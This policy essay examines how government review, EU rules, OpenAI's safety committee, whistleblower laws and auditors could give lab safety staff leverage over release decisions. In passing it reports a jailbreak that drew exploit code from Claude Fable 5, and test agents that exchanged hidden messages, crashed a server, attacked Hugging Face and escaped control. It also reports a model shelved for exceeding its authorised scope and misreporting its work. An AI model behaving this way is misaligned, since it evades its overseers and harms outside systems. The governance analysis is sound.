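Ten days after the order, the government stopped a model that was already on sale. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners working on cyber defence.

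Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report. Anthropic received a directive at 5:21 pm on 12 June to cut off access to Fable 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

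*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department relied on national security export controls. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it responded to an order about foreigners by disabling Fable and Mythos for everyone. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes the order as the first government intervention to suspend general access to a model.

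Anthropic complied but disagreed. It wrote that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It argued that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. In the later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the result.

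The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 four days later. In between, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. It stops the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to work with the government's testers, and computing power for their research.

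Before the directive, Dario Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Bove adds that the risk of the government switching off Anthropic's models would be a concern for the company's planned share sale.

The public dispute was between the government and Anthropic, and very little is known about what Anthropic's safety staff thought. The company says it doubled the number of people working on cyber safeguards in the month before launch, which suggests that management supported the safety staff. In its two statements, it names no safety lead and mentions no internal objection to the launch.

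Even so, the Fable 5 dispute differs from those in which nobody could make a lab wait. If Politico is right, a chief executive refused a request for caution, and the government used a legal power to get what it wanted within days. That power can also be crude. The directive would have kept foreign nationals, who likely include some of a lab's safety researchers, from working on the model whose safeguards the government wanted fixed.

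### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to make GPT-5.6 generally available in late June. It showed the government its plans and the model's capabilities beforehand, and officials asked the company to release it first to a small group of partners. *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* cites a report by The Information that Sam Altman told employees about the change at a company meeting.

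The limited preview began on 26 June. OpenAI wrote that it had told the government who was taking part, and Altman publicly called the change "bad news". Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes these statements and argues that OpenAI almost certainly knew what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier.

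The request had no known legal force. An unnamed source told Axios that the government stepped in because it wanted to be sure of the safeguards on a model with "Mythos-like" capability, as quoted in thezvi's *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*. The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision to release the model, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*.

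The only known change was in who could use GPT-5.6, and for how long. Officials may have asked for better safeguards during the negotiations, but OpenAI's quoted statement and Altman's post don't mention any, and they don't mention the safety staff either. Someone at OpenAI may have wanted a slower launch and welcomed the request, or the whole company may have thought the model was ready.

Afterwards, Altman called the process "very productive" and told CNBC that "you really want to be confident in your safety claims" because otherwise people will quickly become uncomfortable. A chief executive who expects questions from officials needs someone who can answer them, usually the safety lead. The evidence is only one television interview, but it suggests that a review could strengthen the safety lead's position before officials have refused any model.

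### Is the American review voluntary?

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argued in *What Should Be Done* (Hyperdimensional, 26 June) that the order of 2 June had in effect created an involuntary licensing system. When he published the essay, Fable 5 was off the market and OpenAI had just limited GPT-5.6. Ball was about to join OpenAI, but he wrote that the essay did not represent its views.

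According to Ball, nobody, including the administration, knew what a lab had to do to get permission. Without a safety standard, officials would have no basis for granting it, so they would keep refusing. He also doubted that they could write a good standard soon, because the people he knew in the administration had no experience with frontier AI. Delay also costs labs money, because a lab earns back much of a model's training cost in the few months before rivals catch up, and each week of waiting shortens that period.

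Ball's prediction about refusals was too pessimistic. Both models were widely available by mid-July, before the administration had finished its framework. His complaint about unknown requirements has proved more accurate, since the framework is secret.

By contrast, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls the framework voluntary and distinguishes it from what it describes as President Biden's top-down approach. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. In the administration's account, officials responded to two unusually capable models and then allowed both to be released.

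Both descriptions can be partly true. The order itself creates no licence, and a lab can legally decline the review. But the government has shown that it can suspend a model under a different law, so a lab that declines can't be sure its model will stay on the market. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, called the result a "licensing system in disguise" and thought it was worse than formal licensing in one respect, because an informal decision is almost impossible to dispute. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the usual court review of government agencies.

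Some critics doubt that safety was the motive. Adam Thierer of the libertarian R Street Institute said in the institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) that the administration's priorities had apparently shifted to "taking down Anthropic". The Defense Department was already in a separate dispute with the company. The request to OpenAI two weeks later counts somewhat against Thierer's reading, because OpenAI was on better terms with the government and still had to wait.

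For a safety lead, the secrecy matters more than the label. If the criteria were public, he could tell the chief executive that the model would fail a particular test, but when they are secret and officials have a lot of discretion, he can only say that officials may object. The chief executive and the lab's lobbyists are more likely to know the officials, so they may have a better idea of what will happen. An unpredictable government may make a lab more cautious, but it may also lead the lab to put its effort into politics.

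### Europe's power to restrict a model

The EU's AI Act sets out a blocking power in much more detail. The European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission has had this power since August 2026, and it would normally go through several steps:

1. The Commission learns of a possible danger, perhaps from the developer's own reports or from an alert by its panel of independent scientists.
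2. It demands documents and information from the developer.
3. If these aren't enough, or if it needs to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole, it can test the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code.
4. Its AI Office may open talks with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case.
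5. Otherwise the Commission can request specific safeguards, a restriction or a withdrawal.

The Commission can demand safeguards against such a risk only if an evaluation has given it a "serious and substantiated concern". The developer has a right to be heard and can challenge a decision in the EU's courts. Anthropic said it got a letter without details at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, and the European procedure would make a letter like that much less likely. The procedure would also probably take months, and a dangerous model could stay on sale in the meantime.

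The Act calls these measures requests, but the Commission can fine a lab that refuses one, and the lab's general counsel would find continued sales very hard to defend.

The European Commission can order a model off the European market, but it doesn't approve models before release. This power therefore gives a safety lead little help in a dispute over a training run or a model that the lab keeps for itself. It could help in a dispute over a release, because the safety lead can warn the chief executive that the model might later have to be withdrawn from the European market, and that the safety lead's memo would be among the documents the Commission demanded.

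### What Anthropic and OpenAI have proposed

OpenAI and Anthropic both asked for a federal law in June 2026, but they differed mainly over the government's power to block releases. OpenAI published its blueprint on 2 June. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) says that Anthropic followed on 10 June with a framework modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, under which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that Amodei wanted the new agency to have this power from its first day.

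The government suspended Fable 5 two days after Anthropic made its proposal. In its protest, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set by statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It objected to the evidence and the procedure behind the suspension, and a law of the kind it proposed would probably have required more of both.

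Amodei went further in an essay on 30 November, when he also announced Anthropic's own training delay. He called for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. KTVU reported that he also wanted a power to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. He also proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before new models help build their successors.

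A waiting period of two or three months would suit a safety lead who has suspicions but no proof, because it would give him time to look for a problem. Under a testing rule, he has to find one before the model goes into use. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days. But a waiting rule would need to define "help" clearly, because a lab's engineers might use a new model to write ordinary software that its researchers later rely on.

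OpenAI's blueprint would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before public release. Khan quotes its statement that CAISI's role is "not to approve or block deployments". The lab would decide whether to release the model, and it would publish CAISI's findings and explain how it had responded to them. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the lab could release the model without penalty.

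Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, calls this the point where "mandatory" comes closer to "advisory". She particularly objects to granting permission automatically when CAISI misses a deadline, because the rule would bind labs least when CAISI was busiest. A short extension would be safer. She also accepts that OpenAI's design has an advantage, since it keeps a single government censor from standing between a company and its customers.

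CAISI's capacity therefore matters. Axios reported that its yearly budget is $15 million, while the Institute for Progress, another think tank, says CAISI needs $84 million to carry out Trump's AI plan. Khan estimates that a draft House bill would provide roughly $100 million a year, but she expects CAISI to struggle to match industry salaries.

| Scheme | Can it stop a release? | Does it reach training or internal deployment? | Where the safety lead's evidence enters |
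|---|---|---|---|
| US order and August framework | Not by itself; officials have used export controls separately | It reportedly limits staff use during the review | In whatever the lab agrees to share |
| EU AI Act | Yes, within the EU, usually after release | Very little | In papers and test results that the Commission demands |
| Anthropic's framework and Amodei's essay | Yes | Yes, in the November essay | In the tests and the lab's answers to the testers |
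| OpenAI's blueprint | No | Outside assessors would examine it periodically | In the lab's risk evaluation, its published reply to CAISI and protected reports by employees |

OpenAI's plan would still help a safety lead who objects to a launch. If CAISI, the government's tester, found the safeguards weak and the safety lead agreed, he could cite its finding in his argument, and the chief executive would have to publish the finding and her reasons if she launched anyway. The plan would also protect employees who report severe risks to regulators, but Khan notes that it never defines "severe risk", and a worried employee would want to know the definition before reporting.

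OpenAI also wants the federal law to replace state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that Congress could override the state laws quickly, while developing the new tests and training assessors might take years. In the meantime, a safety lead could no longer say that breaking the lab's framework would violate California law, and would have no working federal evaluation to cite instead.

Anthropic's plan strengthens the safety lead's argument, because officials can refuse an application based on his evidence. It also gives the chief executive a stronger reason to control what the safety lead writes. Under either plan, officials may never see the safety lead's view unless the law requires the lab to send it. Legislators could require each application to include his signed, unedited assessment and the chief executive's reply. That requirement would matter more to him than whether the agency can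 block or only advise, if a blocking agency would otherwise never hear from him.

Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, made a proposal that falls between the other two. Axios compares it to FINRA, the body that American stockbrokers fund to police themselves under federal supervision. Reviews would be voluntary at first and could later become a condition of selling a model.

Ball would regulate the lab instead of each model, partly because labs may eventually update models every day, leaving no single release for an official to approve. Private organisations certified by the government would check whether labs follow their safety frameworks and how they make internal decisions. The government could require the largest labs to hold a certificate, or encourage labs to get one by buying only from companies that have one. These private organisations could review a year's overrides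 and how a lab treats its safety staff, but they would be less useful in a dispute about an imminent launch.

### When the government has said yes

The government's power to block a release or training run can also work against a lab's safety lead. Once officials have cleared a model, the chief executive can ask why the safety lead still objects when the government's experts are satisfied.

There is no public record of a chief executive using this argument against her own safety lead, but labs do cite official opinions. When Anthropic put Fable 5 back on sale, it wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic was entitled to report a favourable test, but an employee who still doubted those safeguards would have found the sentence awkward.

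The chief executive would sometimes be right that a pass should reassure the safety lead. Suppose the safety lead thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is dangerous, and a government test catches 60 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of safe ones. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 4.5 per cent. But if the government only repeated tests that the lab had already run, the safety lead's 10 per cent estimate already reflects those results, and the pass should barely change it.

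The order of 2 June concerns hacking abilities, so a model could do well on the NSA's test and still help someone make a biological weapon, or behave deceptively when the lab uses it for research. The safety lead can answer that nobody in government looked at the danger he has in mind. His answer would be more convincing if the approval listed what officials had tested, but that is difficult when the test is classified.

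A law can weaken the argument further by stating that approval doesn't excuse the lab if something goes wrong. OpenAI's blueprint includes a version of this by rejecting blanket protection from liability for severe harms. Whatever the reason, the White House's refusal to say it had approved GPT-5.6 has a similar effect, because OpenAI can't easily claim that the government took responsibility.

Automatic permission after a missed deadline is harder to defend. The chief executive could say that the government had its chance to object, even though it hadn't finished its review. The safety lead might then have been better off without a review.

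### What officials can find out for themselves

Most of the evidence about a new model is inside the lab that made it. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, writes that private owners hold nearly 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power and that most of the people able to evaluate frontier models work for the labs. If the lab chooses what officials see, they may approve a model knowing little more than what the chief executive wanted them to know.

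CAISI has had trouble keeping experts. The White House pushed out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became CAISI's director. Ball cites reports that the rest of its staff were under a stop-work order for much of the period after Anthropic announced Mythos. Hiring from the labs would help, but Khan warns that it brings conflicts of interest. She recommends cooling-off periods and rules about who may work on which company's models.

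The Fable 5 case only partly fits this objection. The government acted on a report by researchers at Amazon, so it didn't rely on Anthropic to disclose the problem, but it had trouble judging how serious the report was. A source told Axios that officials might have avoided export controls if government and industry had agreed on a way to rate jailbreaks. Poorly informed officials may therefore wrongly block a model as well as wrongly allow one.

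Anthropic has since worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to propose a rating for jailbreaks. The rating is based on how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how hard it is to discover. A safety lead could use such a score to tell the chief executive in advance which findings would alarm the government. But the companies would be writing the scale that officials use to judge them, so the government would need to check it independently.

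Officials can check some of a lab's claims themselves. They can test a version of the model with its safeguards removed, and they have classified knowledge of weapons and foreign hackers that the lab lacks. They are much less able to judge whether the lab skipped part of its own process, or whether its staff have seen the model mislead them during months of internal use, so they need people inside the lab for that.

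This dependence could help the safety lead, because he knows what the officials need to find out. Federal law already makes it a crime to knowingly lie to the government about a matter it is responsible for, even in a voluntary review. Leaving something out is usually a crime only if the company had a duty to disclose it. So in a voluntary scheme, a chief executive may be able to withhold the safety lead's memo as long as she says nothing false. If the law required the memo, either he would have to change his mind or she would have to submit his objection with her application.

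## Can the law give power or protection to people inside the lab?

Officials see a safety lead's objection only if someone inside the lab sends it, and that person may risk their job by doing so. Some legal instruments give a committee or an officer inside the lab a power, or protect employees who speak up. A power is of little use to someone whose opponent can dismiss them, so its usefulness depends largely on who can remove the person holding it.

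### What OpenAI's safety committee may do

Four people at OpenAI hold the strongest power of this kind. When the company restructured in October 2025, it needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object, because both supervise charities and a charity controlled OpenAI. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. For OpenAI that means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Both officials made safety commitments a condition of not objecting.

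California's version is a signed contract, the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). It keeps the Safety and Security Committee on the board of the nonprofit foundation, outside the company that runs the business, and gives it several powers:

- It oversees OpenAI's safety and security practices in developing and deploying models.
- It can require measures to reduce a risk, up to halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
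- The company must sign a contract giving it "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security.
- Its chair can attend every meeting of the company's board and receives whatever the directors receive.

At other labs, one of the chief executive's best replies to a safety objection is that the model passed its tests, or that the safety framework lets her accept the remaining risk. OpenAI's committee can accept both points and still halt the release, because its power extends to releases that meet the thresholds.

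Another clause requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when deciding safety and security questions, and to ignore shareholders' financial interests. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A director who opposed a six-week delay because it would cost $231 million would violate the company's certificate of incorporation. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups that opposed the restructuring, considers this the most important concession the attorneys general won.

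But a director can easily turn a commercial argument into one about the mission by saying that a delay would put a less careful rival in the lead and harm humanity, and he may well believe this. The clause covers directors' decisions, but it's less clear how far it applies to the day-to-day management decisions of Sam Altman, who is both a director and the chief executive.

The committee's authority over training and internal deployment is less clear. The agreement mentions halting a release as the furthest step and doesn't mention halting a training run. The approval right might cover training runs, since training is part of developing a model. But the contract creating this right isn't public, and Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has never explained what it counts as a "safety and security" decision. The uncertainty matters because the models that attacked Hugging Face were still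 in testing, so halting a release could not have prevented the attack.

### Who can remove the committee?

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. *Who is Zico Kolter?*, an Associated Press profile that The Independent carried in November 2025, describes the other three members as OpenAI directors, one of them Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led US Cyber Command. Altman sat on the committee until 2024.

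The California agreement names Kolter as the first chair but doesn't say who may remove him. A Delaware board ordinarily chooses the members of its own committees, so the foundation's board can presumably remove him. OpenAI must notify California's attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority, but replacing a stubborn chair with a more agreeable one arguably wouldn't change that authority. Delaware's condition requiring notice of significant changes in corporate governance might cover the replacement.

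Altman has only one vote on the foundation's board, so he can't dismiss Kolter on his own. This makes Kolter much more secure than a safety lead, whom the chief executive can usually reassign. But almost all the directors who could remove Kolter also supervise the business. In early September 2026, Kolter was the only foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. The agreements required OpenAI to have a second such director by late October, and it had not yet named one. The two directors it added in July joined both boards, and both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, according to Not For Private Gain.

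If all four committee members vote and the majority decides, Kolter needs two of the other three to vote with him to halt a model. Even if those colleagues are conscientious, each would have to vote to stop a product whose success they are responsible for in another role.

### Has the committee acted?

Opinions differed when the agreements came out. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business. KPBS (2025) reported that Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, thought the committee was meant to have a "pretty active role" under the deal. That autumn, Kolter would not say whether the committee had ever delayed a release.

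Kolter testified in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, he said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said it had also asked many times for more data before its final review, which delayed the model too, and that nobody had pushed back.

Kolter's testimony is a fair answer to Weissman and the best evidence that a body outside management has slowed a model at OpenAI. But the evidence is weak, because Kolter didn't name the models and the quoted passages give no dates, so both formal requests may have come before 2026 or even before the agreements. The lack of pushback might mean that OpenAI respects the committee, or that the committee has asked only for delays that management would accept. In that case, nobody yet knows what would happen if Altman refused a request.

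The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 looks more like a management decision. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users accurately about its work, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The committee may have taken part, but OpenAI hasn't publicly credited it with the decision.

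The weeks before the Hugging Face attack were a harder test. Not For Private Gain sets out the sequence from OpenAI's own disclosures and press reports:

1. In May, an OpenAI team noticed that agents from separate tests were exchanging messages on an improvised board, but did not grasp what this meant.
2. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test and advised that stopping the test "was not required".
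3. On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later.
4. The following weekend, the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

At each step somebody made the kind of decision the committee exists to oversee, and it isn't known whether anyone told the committee. OpenAI has since said that the committee will supervise the investigation. The committee's members are all part-time directors, and the coalition found no sign that the foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company, although the foundation has hired several people to make grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The coalition wants stricter oversight, and this shapes how it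 reads the evidence, but it still rates OpenAI as compliant on the halting power itself.

The agreement's main gap for a safety lead is that it doesn't guarantee a way to reach the committee. Kolter is entitled to the information the company's directors get, but management prepares most of it. The agreement gives the safety lead no right to address him and doesn't require written objections to be passed on to him. If it required that, the committee's four members, who can stop a release, would hear about every serious dispute over one.

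### What the attorneys general can do

If the company ignored an order to halt a release, the foundation could enforce its contract with the company or replace the company's directors. California's attorney general could take the dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, which the agreement names as the venue. OpenAI can't end the agreement without the attorney general's written consent. The agreement covers only one lab, but it is a mandate because a government can enforce it.

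His position is weaker if the committee never orders a halt, because the agreement leaves that judgment to the committee rather than to him. He could argue in court that the foundation's directors had neglected their mission, but that would take months or years. In the meantime, he can question senior executives at quarterly meetings and members of another foundation committee twice a year.

On 16 November 2026 California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued both OpenAI and the foundation. He had already opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack and served a subpoena, which he announced in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). His office told reporters that OpenAI had left "detailed questions" unanswered, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI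 said that it had engaged constructively with the state and that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem every major lab has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. A judge could decide both claims without ruling on whether the safety committee did its job. The state seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the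 penalty would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The penalty could be far higher if the court instead counted the people a misleading statement reached.

The state also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, which would cost the company much more. No court has ruled on any of this.

Bonta's lawsuit against the foundation may have changed how its directors see their position. They now have a reason to ask the safety lead what went wrong and to record that they asked, but also a reason to side with management, since both are defendants in the same case.

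Other states could not easily reach similar agreements with other labs. The attorneys general had leverage over OpenAI because it was a charity that wanted something from them. Google has never been a charity, and Anthropic set up its trust on its own initiative.

### A named officer under European rules

The EU's Code of Practice requires every lab that signs it to assign responsibility for "systemic risk", the Code's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. A board or similar body oversees the risk, senior executives are responsible for managing it, another executive supports and monitors their work, and someone else provides assurance by checking that the arrangement works.

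The monitoring executive is the closest thing to a safety lead in the European rules. The Code gives a chief risk officer as an example, and says that this executive must not also run the core business activities that create the risk, such as research or product development. A lab therefore can't comply by giving its head of research an extra safety title. The Code also calls for enough staff, money, information and computing power for the people in these jobs. Such a rule might have helped Jan Leike's team at OpenAI in 2024, when management reportedly kept turning down its requests for chips.

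The Code also lists signs of a healthy "risk culture", such as staff who feel able to challenge decisions and are independent enough to discourage excessive risk-taking. European officials can ask about these signs, and a lab whose risk officer had resigned over a lack of computing power would find that awkward to explain.

But the Code doesn't say who may dismiss the officer. The chief executive can ordinarily do so, or can appoint someone who seldom objects. The Code does ensure that a senior person with time for the job and no responsibility for launching products is involved before the decision, but that person has no veto, so the chief executive can still overrule them.

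### Protection for people who speak up

Lab employees asked for legal protection before most of these rules existed. In June 2024, thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked the labs to stop enforcing agreements that bar criticism over risks, and to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked the labs not to punish anyone who went public after other channels had failed.

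The letter set out principles for companies to adopt, but its signatories could not force them to do so. Several laws and rules now provide part of what the signatories wanted.

| Rule | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom | Does it protect a warning about a lawful decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law | The attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate | Yes, if the decision creates such a danger |
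| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of the AI Act | The company, the authorities and, in some cases, the public | Generally not |
| EU Code of Practice | People who learned of the risk through work for a signatory | Systemic risks from its models | The authorities | Yes, though as a commitment by signatories |
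| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill | Employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, Congress or a superior | Yes, if there is such a danger |

The safety lead clearly counts as a covered employee in California. An engineer on the product team who discovers the same problem may not, because dealing with the risk isn't his job. California's general employment law would still protect him if he reported a legal violation, but probably not if he reported a danger that involved no violation.

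SB 53 also requires the largest labs to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must update the person who made the report every month and share reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding any whom the report accuses. A safety lead may not stay anonymous for long, since only a handful of people will know what he knows. But the channel takes his warning beyond the chief executive to the board without requiring him to dissent openly.

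An employee can enforce this protection if the lab retaliates. If he shows that his report contributed to his dismissal, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway for legitimate reasons. He can also ask a court to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and the lab pays his lawyers if he wins.

Suppose again that the safety lead wants four more weeks of tests on a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. This time the framework lets the chief executive accept the risk, so launching now is legal. The safety lead probably has reasonable cause to report a specific and substantial danger if the results show the model guiding a novice past a difficult step, but probably not if he just thinks the testing was thin. Here the results are worrying but inconclusive, so an employment lawyer would struggle to tell him whether the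 law would protect him. Real disputes will often be like this, because the chief executive usually agrees with the safety lead when the evidence is overwhelming.

A safety lead who argues with the chief executive and loses, but never reports anything, gets very little from these laws. The chief executive can still decide that he is difficult to work with and replace him. SB 53 prohibits punishing him for a protected warning, including one made directly to the chief executive, but it doesn't guarantee that he keeps his job. He would therefore be wise to put a serious warning in writing, in words close to those of the statute, before the chief executive decides to reorganise his department.

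In Europe, the directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It covers more people than SB 53 and also protects reports of acts that defeat the purpose of a rule without technically breaking it. Unlike SB 53, it protects some disclosures to the press, for example when the authorities have failed to act or the public faces imminent danger. It is unclear how much the directive helps someone who works in San Francisco for an American employer.

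Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bipartisan AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Congress does not appear to have passed it. The bill would mainly add a federal remedy for a safety lead in California. Colleagues in other states, and contractors everywhere, would gain more because California's SB 53 does little for them.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump said he would name someone to oversee it.

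A safety lead might want these arrangements, since a board committee could hear his objection and an auditor could read it later. But the accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported. Each company also chooses its own directors and can pick people who rarely disagree with the chief executive, so the accord doesn't give the safety lead a protector who is independent of management.

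He can still quote it. A chief executive who stood beside the president and promised a board committee would be embarrassed to keep a dispute from that committee a month later.

The accord might gain some legal force indirectly. Bonta's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's assurances about safety were deceptive, and if the court agrees, a lab that publicly claims to follow the accord while ignoring it could face a similar case in California. A chief executive worried about such a case could put the internal controls into practice, or describe them so vaguely that nobody could call the description false.

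### Evaluators who work inside the lab

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a lab with nearly the same access as an employee. The news agency ANI reported that Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026, without waiting for other companies, and that Altman promised to do the same. Critics say the programme OpenAI started in November doesn't give evaluators enough interviews with staff or enough access to internal Slack messages.

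Those two kinds of access matter most in a dispute. An evaluator who can test a model learns roughly what the safety lead learned from testing it, and can back him up. METR's autumn finding that Anthropic's progress on some tasks had sped up could help a safety lead argue for more time. But test results won't show that management overruled someone. To learn that, the evaluator would need to talk to staff or read the exchange in which it happened.

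The Hugging Face attack shows how an evaluator inside the lab might help. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, published their investigation of the agents' behaviour on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack. An evaluator who had been reading the responders' messages on 27 June, and had no stake in finishing the test, could have asked why stopping it "was not required". The responders might have had a convincing answer, and the evaluator might have missed the significance of the message board, as OpenAI's own team did.

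The lab decides which evaluators to invite, on what terms and for how long. An evaluator who needs the lab's permission to return next year may soften his questions, though losing one client would hurt an established organisation with other work less than losing his job would hurt a safety lead. A law could fix this by having a regulator appoint the evaluators or by requiring the regulator's consent before a lab removes one. The current promises contain no such rule.

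### An auditor who reports to the board

Large companies already have internal audit teams, which check whether the company's risk management works. The chief executive can't easily silence these teams because they report to the board instead of to senior management. Schuett (2024) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that AI labs need such a team too. It could find safety practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risk, and receive reports from whistleblowers.

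Internal auditing standards call for the board to approve the appointment and removal of the head of internal audit. At a lab that followed them, the head of audit would be harder to dismiss than the safety lead. The safety lead judges whether a model is dangerous, while the auditor judges whether the company makes such decisions properly. For example, an auditor with no view on biological weapons could still establish that the safety lead's memo never reached the chief executive.

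Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, compare three things an auditor could examine:

- *Models*: whether the tests for dangerous capabilities are sound. This gives the most direct evidence, but it costs the most, interferes most with releases and goes out of date fastest.
- *Systems*: whether security, monitoring and incident response work in practice. The cost and disruption are moderate.
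- *Governance*: who decides, how concerns reach the top and what controls exist on overrides. This is the cheapest of the three and its findings last longest, because such arrangements change slowly.

A governance audit would help the safety lead most. For every release from the past year, an auditor could check whether anyone objected, who saw the objection, and whether the chief executive recorded her reasons. This requires patience and access to files more than expertise in AI. A systems audit might have caught OpenAI's failure in the summer of 2026, since the company has admitted that its tools for monitoring models' reasoning did not run on the tests that led to the attack.

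The EU Code pushes labs in this direction. Gomez and colleagues explain that signatories must make someone responsible for assessing how well they manage systemic risk and must report the results to the board. Signatories can choose how to organise the work. OpenAI also promised California that its company board would have an audit and risk committee of only independent directors. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain could find no public confirmation that the committee existed.

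Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows a company down, that senior management can capture it, and that its value depends on whether individual auditors can recognise a bad practice. He cites research on other companies that links internal audit to stronger controls and less fraud. Those studies mostly find an association, which may exist because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors. The findings also may not apply to AI labs, because fraud is easier to define than a reckless model release.

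Timing is also a problem. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that labs release a major model about every 110 days, so a lab audited yearly will release about three between reports. They suggest quarterly or ad hoc reviews instead. These would find problems sooner but take more of the safety team's already scarce time.

### Before the decision and after it

Most of these people can examine a decision. Few can affect it before the chief executive acts.

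| Instrument | Who can remove the person it relies on | When it first helps the safety lead |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety committee | Presumably the foundation's board | Before release, if the committee hears of the dispute |
| Risk officer under the EU Code | Ordinarily the chief executive | From the start of a project |
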